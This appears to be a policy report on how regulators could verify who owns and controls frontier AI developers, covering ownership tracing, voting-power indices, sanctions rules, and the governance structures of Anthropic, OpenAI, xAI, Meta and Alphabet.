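| Proxies and powers of attorney | Who votes for whom | Attendance and vote counts from shareholder meetings | One person voting for several holders |
| Fund agreements | Who runs an investing fund, and who can remove them | The fund's own filings, at home and abroad | An investor in the fund who can direct its vote |
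| Proof of payment | Whose money bought the stake | The name on the ledger | Money from someone the filing doesn't mention |

Two federal filings would also help. A company that raises money privately usually files a notice with the SEC, Form D, that names its directors and executive officers and gives the amount raised. A schedule in its corporate tax return lists anyone who directly owns 20% or more of its voting stock. DIGIT could ask the developer for its copy of that schedule, which was filed with the IRS under separate penalties for false statements.

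No single person can vouch for the whole file. The chief executive and the head of legal affairs should sign to confirm that it is complete and that they know of no other agreement about votes or board seats. They can't know what an investor has signed privately, so each holder of 5% or more should state separately whether it holds the shares for itself or for someone else, with the manager signing for a fund. An outside lawyer should then certify that they have seen the original documents, and accept liability as in the Slovak model.

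Penhallow AI, the invented company with 100 shares, shows why the proxies belong in the file. Its two largest investors hold 24 shares each, and its declaration names both correctly. Suppose 20 employees with two shares each have given their proxies to one of those investors, who can therefore cast 24 + 40 = 64 votes. The names and shareholdings on the ledger are all correct, yet an investor with a declared stake of 24% controls any ordinary vote. An official would find this by comparing the ledger with the vote count from the last shareholder meeting.

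Some signs of a false declaration appear only when officials compare several documents. Investors who each hold 4.9% may share an address or a lawyer, or a director may owe the seat to someone the declaration doesn't name. Officials could also interview the named owners separately and ask how each decided to vote on the last disputed matter. Someone acting as a front for the real owner may have trouble answering, but so may a busy investor who leaves voting decisions to a lawyer.

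Developers would object that side letters contain prices and other commercial terms. DIGIT could let them black out the prices, or read the papers at a law firm's office without taking copies. Reviewing documents would not reveal a spoken understanding between a founder and a backer. It also would not show who can copy the model weights, which has to be established through technical checks.

### Whether Illinois's auditors could do the work

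Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. Illinois does not appear to require an ownership statement like New York's, so its auditors would have no such declaration to check.

Auditors might be able to answer part of the question of who controls a developer. An auditor asked to confirm that Anthropic's board had consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the scaling policy would need the board minutes, and could reasonably ask who appointed the directors. The auditor would then learn how the policy is formally changed, but probably not learn about side letters, proxies or the investors behind a fund.

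Illinois could extend the audit to ownership by amending its law, or New York could request the extension. DIGIT could require an auditor's certificate with each ownership statement and accept one from the firm that already does the Illinois audit. The firm would need corporate lawyers as well as AI engineers. An annual audit would miss an investor who gained control in February and used it in March, unless a change of control triggered a new check.

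Illinois still has a good reason to make the change. An independent auditor should have no ties to the people who control the developer, and it cannot rule out such ties until it knows who those people are.

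## Tracing holdings through companies and funds

A declaration can pass every check and still name only a company or a fund as an AI developer's shareholder. To find the people behind it, officials have to trace the ownership upwards layer by layer and work out how much of the developer each person ultimately holds. The arithmetic is simple, but it gives different results for a person's financial stake and their voting power.

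### Two ways to count an indirect stake

Suppose X owns 60% of company A, which owns 30% of a developer. X also owns 40% of company B, which owns 20% of the same developer.

One method multiplies the percentages along each chain and adds the results:

(0.60 × 0.30) + (0.40 × 0.20) = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26

This is the right way to work out X's share of the profits. If the developer paid out £100 in profits, and A and B passed on everything they received, X would get £26.

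The other method counts a company's whole stake if X controls the company, and none of it otherwise. X has a majority of A and can decide how A votes, so A's full 30% counts. B's 20% does not count because X has only a minority of B. The total is 30%, which is a better estimate of the votes X can direct.

The gap is much wider for Elon Musk's holding in xAI through SpaceX. Multiplying the stakes gives him about 42% of xAI, while the control rule gives him 100% because he has most of SpaceX's votes.

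The control rule can also miss a large stake. If X owned 49% of each of three companies that together owned the whole developer, multiplying the stakes would attribute 49% of the developer to X, while the control rule would attribute none. Yet X would probably dominate all three companies, unless the other shareholders in each voted together.

### The American sanctions rule

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, uses a version of the control rule. Americans must freeze the property of a "blocked" person. Under OFAC's 50% rule, a company is also blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that OFAC has historically applied this test only to ownership, not to control.

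If X were under sanctions, A would be blocked because X owns 60% of it, and A's entire 30% stake in the developer would count as blocked ownership. B's stake would not count because B would not be blocked. With only 30% of its shares blocked, the developer could carry on business, although Americans would have to freeze A's shares in it.

Now suppose X buys another 10% of B. X's share of the developer's profits rises only from 26% to 28%. But X now owns 50% of B, so B becomes blocked. B's 20% stake in the developer is then added to A's 30%, and because the total is 50%, the developer becomes blocked too. Anyone who knows the rule can avoid this by stopping at 49% of B. The Commerce Department has written a similar 50% rule for export controls.

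OFAC no longer accepts this arithmetic as a complete defence. In June 2025 it announced a penalty of about $216 million against GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, for managing investments for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian oligarch. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC rejected the opinion because GVA's senior managers had dealt personally with Kerimov and his nephew, and knew that Kerimov still had an interest in the shares.

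IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, had written assurances that its investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions. It still paid $11.5 million to settle because its staff knew the money came from Kerimov. AI regulators should therefore be wary of relying on signed statements from investors. They should also ask a fund's managers whom they deal with when the investor has a decision to make.

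### Companies that own each other

Sometimes two companies hold shares in each other, as in some Japanese and Korean business groups. Multiplying stakes along the chains then never ends, because each pass around the loop adds another small stake. Matrix algebra gives the total of these stakes in one calculation.

Let W be a table of direct holdings, in which the entry in row i and column j is i's share of company j. Multiplying W by itself gives every chain with two links, multiplying by W again gives every chain with three, and so on. The total is

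T = W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the inverse, the matrix version of dividing. The sum is finite if the largest eigenvalue of W, which measures how strongly repeated multiplication grows or shrinks the entries, is below one. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) notes that ownership networks always meet this condition. It would fail only if a group of companies owned one another completely, with no outside owner. The entries must also all measure the same right, because multiplying a share of votes by a share of profits has no useful meaning.

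Suppose a founder owns 70% of a holding company and the developer owns the other 30%. The holding company owns 40% of the developer, and outside investors own 60%. The founder's direct chain gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. Each trip round the loop multiplies a stake by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the founder's total share of the developer is

0.28 × (1 + 0.12 + 0.12² + …) = 0.28 / (1 − 0.12) = 0.318

The matrix formula gives this figure and all the others:

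| Owner | Direct share of holding company | Direct share of developer | Total share of holding company | Total share of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 70% | 0% | 79.5% | 31.8% |
| Outside investors | 0% | 60% | 20.5% | 68.2% |
| Holding company | 0% | 40% | 13.6% | 45.5% |
| Developer | 30% | 0% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

The founder and the outside investors together own 100% of the developer. The rows for the two companies show shares that those people own through them, so an official should leave these rows out of the total to avoid counting the same shares more than once. *The network of global corporate control* (2011), a study of ownership links among transnational companies, corrects for a similar overestimate of control in large networks.

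### Why percentages mislead about votes

If three shareholders hold 49%, 48% and 3% of a developer and a simple majority decides each vote, any two of them can outvote the third. The shareholder with 3% therefore has as much voting power as either of the others.

The Shapley–Shubik index, published in 1954, measures a shareholder's voting power. If shareholders join one side of a vote one at a time, the pivotal shareholder is the one whose votes give that side a majority. A shareholder's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which they are pivotal. When a company has three shareholders, and any two of them hold a majority but none holds one alone, the second to join is always pivotal. Each shareholder comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third.

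Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, a review of such methods, give the general formula:

index of i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out shareholder i. Here s is the number of members in S, n is the number of shareholders, and v is 1 if a group has enough votes to win and 0 otherwise. For the 3% holder, the only groups that contribute are the 49% holder alone and the 48% holder alone. Each adds 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, for a total of one third.

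New York's 5% rule would list the two large shareholders and leave out the small one. If the largest bought two of the small shareholder's three percentage points, it would have 51%. Its index would rise from one third to one, and the others' would fall to zero.

Voting power can also exceed ownership when shares are held through another company. If a company holds 3% of a developer's shares but a third of the votes, and Y owns 60% of that company, multiplying the two stakes gives Y only 1.8% of the developer. But Y decides how the company votes, and so has a third of the voting power.

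Another measure, the Banzhaf index, ignores the order of joining and counts the winning groups that would lose without a given shareholder. It also gives each shareholder one third of the power in this case, but the two measures can differ. With holdings of 50%, 49% and 1%, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the largest shareholder 67% of the power, and the normalised Banzhaf index gives it 60%. There is no obvious reason to prefer either figure.

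A bigger weakness is that neither index accounts for which shareholders are likely to vote together. If the 49% and 3% holders always vote together, they are in effect one shareholder with 52%, and the 48% holder has no power. The indices also treat each vote as a separate game, so they work poorly for companies that own each other. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) notes that no such model has been universally adopted in corporate finance. For an AI developer with a handful of large holders, an official would probably learn more by listing the combinations of holders that can win a vote and then asking which of them have ever voted together.

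*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from Anthropic's final prospectus that a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Amazon has 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but neither has a general vote. There is little need to calculate a voting-power index here, because the founders' majority gives their company an index of one on general matters and every other holder zero. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the non-voting shares generally turn into voting shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A buyer can therefore acquire votes that the seller never had, which someone tracing holdings could easily miss.

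### Venture funds and special-purpose vehicles

The investors in a venture fund, called limited partners, supply nearly all the money, while a general partner runs the fund and votes its shares. Suppose a venture fund holds 8% of a developer and a pension fund supplied 60% of the venture fund's money. The pension fund's stake in the developer is 4.8% before fees, but it has no say in how the venture fund votes. The general partner votes the whole 8%, even if it supplied only 1% of the money. Officials therefore need separate tables of holdings for money and votes.

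Funding announcements are more useful for the second table. Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round led by ICONIQ, Fidelity Management & Research Company and Lightspeed Venture Partners, and named "affiliated funds of BlackRock" among the other investors. Most of these investors manage other people's money and probably vote any voting shares bought with it.

Special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) add more layers. Each one pools investors' money to buy a single asset, which may be a stake in another SPV. Wallstreetcn's *SpaceX即将上市，但先别急着开香槟*, a Chinese version of a Forbes article, describes stacks of three SPVs, each a separate legal entity. In its example, an investor puts $2 million into a stack where every layer charges a 2% management fee and 20% of the gains. If the stake grows to $10 million in two years, nearly $5 million goes to the middlemen. Multiplying the ownership percentages at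 each layer ignores these fees, so it would badly overstate what the investor gets.

SPVs also suit companies that want to stay private. Since 2012 an American company has been able to have 2,000 shareholders, rather than 500, before it must register its shares and publish accounts. An SPV with hundreds of investors can appear on the share register as a single shareholder.

Anthropic (2026) warns that it does not permit special purpose vehicles (SPVs) to acquire its shares, that any transfer of its stock without board approval is void, and that it will not record such a transfer on its books. The ban makes the share ledger simpler, but it cannot stop an approved shareholder from signing a private contract to pass on the profits from their shares. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) describes SPVs that work this way as nearly impossible for companies to police.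 It also reports that some SPVs claiming to hold Anthropic shares are on file with the SEC, and that Delaware law complicates any restriction a company imposes on shares after someone has acquired them.

With such a contract, an employee could stay on the ledger and keep the votes while an outsider gets the money. If the contract also specifies how the employee must vote, the outsider controls the votes too.

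Staff can also sell openly through a tender offer, in which a private company lets employees sell some of their shares to investors it has approved. At Penhallow AI, the invented developer with 100 shares, 24 employees hold two shares each. If each sold one share to an investor that already held 24%, the investor's stake would double to 48%, three votes short of a majority. Each sale would be only 1% of the company, so officials need to see the buyer's total stake after the offer closes.

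An official should trace ownership upwards from the developer's ledger, because starting from investors who believe they own part of the developer is risky. *When pre-IPO shares are too good to be true* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes SEC allegations that fund advisers sold stakes they had never bought in SpaceX, OpenAI and other start-ups. In one complaint, the SEC accuses a New York adviser of taking at least $1.27 million and sending false account statements (InvestmentNews, *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors*, 2026). The SEC has begun to demand proof that SPVs hold the shares they advertise, according to *SEC vai à caça de fundos que prometem acesso à SpaceX* (Jucca, 2026).

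### Where the trail stops

Each kind of holder calls for a different document.

| Name on the share ledger | Who votes the shares | Document that restarts the trail |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | The general partner | Partnership agreement and list of partners |
| SPV | Usually its manager | Operating agreement and investor list, for every layer |
| Nominee | Whoever instructs the nominee | Nominee agreement; record of who paid |
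| Employee who has promised shares to a buyer | The employee, unless the contract gives the buyer a say | The contract with the buyer |
| Listed company | People its board authorises | Its annual proxy statement, which lists its largest holders |
| Cede & Co. | Mostly brokers' customers and fund managers | Filings by holders of more than 5% |

Cede & Co., the nominee of the central depository for American shares, is the registered holder of most listed stock. Anthropic's share ledger has therefore probably become less informative since its shares began trading in November 2026, while its public filings have become much more informative. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned, and outsiders had to estimate it until the prospectus gave the figure five months later.

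Most of the other documents are private, but an adviser to private funds has to file Form ADV with the SEC. The form lists each fund's general partner and the number of investors, but not the investors' names. Outsiders can usually use it to trace holdings only one layer past the ledger.

The next layer of ownership can take a lot of effort to trace, as SpaceX shows. Before the company listed, an investor named Iqbaljit Kahlon regularly bought its shares through his firm, packaged them into funds and sold pieces to others, according to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. SpaceX kept its full ownership secret. A business dispute in Delaware then led Kahlon to testify under oath that some Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table", the company's list of shareholders. He also described investors who came in through offshore vehicles. ProPublica asked 13 lawyers and other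 experts about SpaceX's preference for offshore vehicles, and 12 could think of no purpose except concealment.

The investors' names came out later still. Gadget Review's *Chinese Investors Quietly Bought Into SpaceX Before IPO Buzz* reports that ProPublica went to court for the list and won after an appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. It included about a dozen investors with links to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Since SpaceX now owns xAI, any of them who kept their stake indirectly own a small part of a frontier developer. They could not outvote Musk, who holds a majority of the votes, so the list is better evidence of who had money in the company than of who controlled it.

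### Research on global ownership networks

Economists have used these calculations to map corporate control across the world. One method, from a 1999 study by Rafael La Porta and colleagues, traces each chain upwards through every shareholder with more than a fixed share of the votes, such as 20%, until it reaches someone nobody else controls. Abeltino and colleagues find the method clear and widely used, but object that it overlooks minority shareholders and intermediaries. Both matter when funds own most of a developer's shares.

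*The network of global corporate control* instead calculated how control accumulates along all the ownership chains at once. Its simple rule gave a majority shareholder full control of a company, and it also tested versions that left minority shareholders with some control. It found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, controlled companies that earned nearly 80% of the revenue of all transnational corporations. Most of these shareholders were large financial institutions. Abeltino and colleagues also cite a 2018 study that used a different measure and found that fewer than 2% of shareholders controlled over 80% of the world's listed capital.

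These figures are better evidence of concentrated voting rights than of a small group directing the world's companies. An asset manager may vote shares in thousands of companies on behalf of millions of savers without trying to run any of them, and shareholdings alone cannot show whether the 737 ever acted together.

*Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) combines voting power with chains of ownership. Its Network Power Index extends the Shapley–Shubik idea from one company to a whole network, using repeated simulations to estimate how often each owner is decisive. A companion measure, Network Power Flow, also tracks the influence that passes through intermediaries, instead of assigning all the control to the decisive owner. It seems more useful for AI developers, because a fund's general partner is one of those intermediaries.

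All these methods need a table of known shareholdings, and for a private AI developer much of the table is blank. The table also omits side letters, proxies and informal promises about votes. Even a small missing holding can matter. In the example with holdings of 49%, 48% and 3%, a researcher who could not identify the smallest shareholder would know who held 97% of the shares but still not know who could decide a vote.

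### Recording ownership in a form that officials can trace

Companies usually know more about their direct shareholders than about the people several layers up the ownership chain. Open Ownership's *Leveraging shareholder data for beneficial ownership transparency* therefore recommends using shareholder records to check declarations of beneficial owners and to map the whole ownership network. The records are most reliable where an entry in the register makes someone the legal owner, as with many land registers. Open Ownership knows of no country with a comprehensive system for combining shareholder and beneficial ownership data.

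Delaware has no public register of shareholders, but under its law a company's stock ledger determines who may vote. New York could ask each developer for that ledger, then ask every holder of 5% or more to name its direct owners, and repeat the request at each level. It would also need to include smaller holders whose votes could be decisive.

The answers would have to fit together. The Legal Entity Identifier system already publishes data on companies' parents, but it covers only parents that include the company in their consolidated accounts, so it leaves out most minority investors. Open Ownership's Beneficial Ownership Data Standard, a common format for ownership records, is a better fit. It keeps separate records for people, for entities and for the relationships between them, and each relationship can state the type of right, the exact share and the dates. The venture fund with 8%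 of a developer would look roughly like this:

| Owner | Owned | Right | Share | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Developer | Profits | 8% | March 2025 |
| Fund | Developer | Votes | 8% | March 2025 |
| Pension fund | Fund | Profits, before fees | 60% | June 2023 |
| General partner | Fund | Decides how the fund votes | 100% | June 2023 |

Software could calculate both the money and the votes from these rows. The dates would also let an official work out who could direct the fund's votes on the day a developer's shareholders changed its charter.

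## Reading special shares, trusts and foundations

A table of shareholdings is least useful when one share carries more power than billions of others. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, and the holders of two of them, which pay nothing, choose its whole board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation chooses the board. To find out who controls either developer, an official has to read its charter and related agreements.

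### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, offering 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. The public could buy only one of the company's five share classes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days earlier, sets out the rights each class carries.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
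|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company of seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
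| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes most of the directors |

According to Zinner, the general vote fills three of the board's seven seats and the trust fills the other four. The founders can win all three general seats without anyone else's support. According to the filing, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

The founders' 50.1% and the trust's four board seats can't be added together because they measure different things. The founders' share decides general shareholder votes, including most investor proposals. The trust's share has no vote on those proposals, but the directors it elects can outvote the founders' directors on the board.

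### How seven founders use one share

The Class F share belongs to a company called the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its members as chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic told a reporter that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). An official needs the LLC's own membership list because a newspaper's list of founders could be wrong.

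The members decide by majority how to vote the share. If most of them cannot agree, it follows the split among the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. Suppose a fraction *a* of the Class A votes supports a proposal while the founders are deadlocked. The total in favour is then

0.499*a* + 0.501*a* = *a*

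so the Class A shareholders decide the matter. Any four of the seven founders can prevent this by agreeing with each other.

The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, control of the share can pass to fewer and fewer founders. With three left, any two could cast 50.1% of the general vote, and those two could be the Amodeis, who are brother and sister.

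The founders also don't need to keep much of their stock to keep control. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did that, they would together own 33.6 million shares, less than 0.2% of the company, and still hold a majority of the general vote. With ten-vote shares like SpaceX's, holders need about 9% of the equity for a majority.

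For now, the founders' Class A shares raise their share of the general vote from 50.1% to about 57%, if they all vote the same way. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold about a third of the company in non-voting Class N stock, which leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares. The founders hold 1.68 billion of those, or at least 14%, which gives them another 7% of the general vote.

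A founder can give shares to charity and still vote them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two irrevocable proxies filed with Anthropic's prospectus let Dario Amodei vote shares that belong to charities. If a founder with 240 million shares gave away 192 million on such terms, the charities would receive any dividends and sale proceeds from those shares, but the founder would still cast all 240 million votes.

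Under Delaware law, a proxy is irrevocable only while its holder has a sufficient legal interest in the shares or the company. An official should check what that interest is and when it ends. It would also help to know whether a charity can free itself of the proxy by selling the shares.

### Who the trustees are

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim rather than particular people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who manage its property badly, but nobody stands to gain personally from suing careless trustees of a purpose trust.

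The trust has seats for five trustees, four of which were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors and says they own no equity in the company. Cory Weinberg, a reporter at the technology news site The Information, reports that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. Without shares, they don't profit when the share price rises, but they would lose that pay if they lost their seats.

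The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Terms last one year, and trustees can serve any number of them. With four in office, three can appoint a new trustee and presumably decide whether a current one stays. So three people whom no shareholder elected can choose most of the company's board.

Anthropic's trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing another trustee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill that committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", meaning one where a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Notice gives Amodei, a founder, time to object to a trustee before the appointment, but not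 a veto.

The trust also has to fill all its board seats to have a majority. In early October, it had filled only three of its four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left the board evenly split, with three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, and under the charter of the time the chief executive broke ties.

According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, filling one of the trust's four seats also requires additional approval. An official should look up this clause first, because whoever gives that approval might be able to keep the seat empty and limit the trust to half of a six-member board.

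Even with all its seats full, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can delay an Anthropic model only by choosing directors who might order the delay and removing them if they don't.

### Who can override the trust

The founders cannot use their 50.1% to abolish the trust's rights. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share. According to loops, converting that share into ordinary stock under the pre-listing charter required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes.

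But a trust has its own governing agreement, and anyone who can rewrite or dissolve the trust doesn't need to change the charter. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the agreement. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

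Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its registration statement. For three years, outsiders had known that an override existed but could not check who could use it. The disclosure came about because of securities law, not AI law, so a developer that stays private may never have to publish such an agreement.

The listing also changed who can use the override. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares therefore matter more than their limited votes suggest. Employees can protect the trust if they are willing to refuse the founders, but if they usually follow the founders, the trust will stay independent only until a serious disagreement.

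Employees are not independent of the company either. They lose their Class E shares if they leave for a competitor, according to Rijo, and managers decide whom to hire and dismiss. An official would want to know what majority of employees an override requires, and whether the company could dismiss opponents or issue more Class E shares before the vote.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of either special share. Once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, so a hostile shareholder could not replace all the elected directors in one year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak because the stated purpose is "the responsible development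 and maintenance of advanced AI", and a new owner could call almost any plan responsible.

### What the legal tests would find at Anthropic

If the seven founders split the Class F vote equally, each has 50.1 / 7, or about 7.2%. Their own Class A shares add about one percentage point each, and the charities' proxies add an unknown amount for Dario Amodei. Unless that amount is very large, no individual reaches a 25% threshold, although the seven together hold a clear majority.

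| Test | Who it would name | Who it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of votes, applied to individuals | Probably nobody | The founders and trustees |
| British rule on joint arrangements | Perhaps all seven founders | The trustees |
| Right to appoint most of the board | The trustees | The founders |
| More than 5% of Class A, under US securities law | Large funds, and the founders if they count as a group | The trustees |
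| New York's 50% rule, if "interest" means equity | Nobody | The founders and trustees |
| New York's 50% rule, if "interest" means votes | The Founder LLC | The trustees, and the founders by name |

It is uncertain whether the founders meet the "substantially all" condition of the British rule. Their agreement determines how they vote the Class F share. If each founder can vote their Class A shares freely, a lawyer could argue that the arrangement is not joint, even though the Class F share alone decides the result.

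An appointment test suits the trust better because it does not depend on the size or value of the trustees' holding. But it would miss the founders, who can decide a general shareholder vote and perhaps help to remove the trust.

Under the 50% rule for listed companies in New York's section 1428, Anthropic's list of owners will be empty if "interest" means a financial stake. If it means votes, the list will name only the Founder LLC, which holds 50.1% of them. The trust will not appear in either case. If Anthropic had stayed private, the 5% rule would at least have added Amazon and Google, provided that non-voting shares counted.

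The state could fix much of this by adopting Nasdaq's definition of a controlled company, which covers the trust because it is based on votes in the election of directors. New York's office would still need to ask for the names of the trustees and the LLC's members.

### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit above it the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them at any time.

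At the restructuring, the foundation received about 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises enough over many years. Sales of new shares since then will have diluted these stakes unless the holders bought more.

A test based on equity would therefore have ranked Microsoft slightly above the foundation, although Microsoft could not appoint any directors. Microsoft's leverage comes from its contracts, including its rights to use OpenAI's models. If both stakes fell below 25%, an equity test with that threshold would identify neither, even though the foundation's control of the board would not have changed.

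The foundation's directors choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. In October 2025, all of them except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's safety and security committee, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. The foundation had the formal power to dismiss the company's board, but the directors who sat on both boards would have had to dismiss themselves.

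Attorneys general could influence the restructuring because they supervise charities, and the nonprofit's assets had to go on serving its charitable purpose. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed both states not to object. They agreed not to block the plan on several conditions:

- the foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors;
- on questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests;
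- the safety committee stays with the foundation and can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a release;
- within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board;
- the attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The second condition goes further than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against the public purpose. For safety decisions, OpenAI's directors are supposed to disregard shareholders' financial interests entirely. This is hard to prove because a board that wants to release a model can describe nearly any commercial reason as serving the mission. An investigator would need the minutes and the papers the directors saw.

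The condition about separate directors is much easier to verify, since anyone can compare two lists of names. It is also modest, because two independent members can ask awkward questions but would be outvoted if everyone else disagreed with them.

Notice to public officials may be the most useful part of the agreement, because it comes before control changes. Anthropic made no such agreement with an attorney general when it created its founders' share.

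### The November 2023 board crisis

An earlier version of the same nonprofit used its full formal power, with poor results. In November 2023, the nonprofit's six-member board controlled the group of companies that owned OpenAI's business. Investors could not elect any board members, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat.

On Friday 17 November, four directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nobody had the legal power to reverse their decision.

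By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

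Holding out would have left the board in charge of a company with hardly any staff, because the employees could leave and Microsoft had the money and computing power to hire them.

An official could have seen parts of this beforehand, including that OpenAI depended on one supplier for computing, that employees' wealth depended on the share price, and that a rival employer could hire the whole staff at once. The official could not have confidently predicted the outcome from any one of these facts, but together they would have been reason to look beyond the board's legal power.

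The directors' formal power still won them some concessions. Altman did not return to the board at first, and he accepted an outside investigation. He regained his seat in March 2024, after the law firm conducting it found that the board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct did not require his removal. The directors had explained their decision badly and had no lasting successor ready. A better-prepared board might have succeeded, so this one case cannot show that formal power always fails.

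OpenAI's executives and staff had to threaten to destroy the company to defeat its board. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, their counterparts at Anthropic could defeat the trust with a vote. That process would be more orderly, but it would also make the trustees less likely to start a fight they expect to lose. The absence of open conflict between Anthropic's trust and its founders is therefore weak evidence that they agree.

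### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

The other large American developers belong to listed companies with no trust or foundation above the board. The founders of those companies keep control through shares that carry ten votes each, which is the usual multi-class structure.

| Developer | Parent | Who can choose most of the board | Their votes in the parent | Their equity in the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
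| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk | 79% to 85% | About 42% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | More than 50% | Less than 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Just over half between them | Roughly a tenth between them |

Control of SpaceX is the easiest to determine, because Musk is the controller under every test based on votes in the parent company. SpaceX also shows that a stated mission can mean little when one person controls the company. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation and dropped that status in 2024, but the public did not learn of the change until 2025.

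Zuckerberg has over half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, according to Weinberg. The formula used for SpaceX gives a 14% stake held entirely in ten-vote shares about 62% of the votes.

Alphabet is harder to classify. It has ten-vote, one-vote and non-voting shares, and its two founders each hold roughly a quarter of the votes. A modest gift of shares could therefore take either founder off a register that uses a 25% threshold, though their combined power would hardly change. If they disagreed, other shareholders would decide the vote, as Anthropic's Class A holders would in a deadlock.

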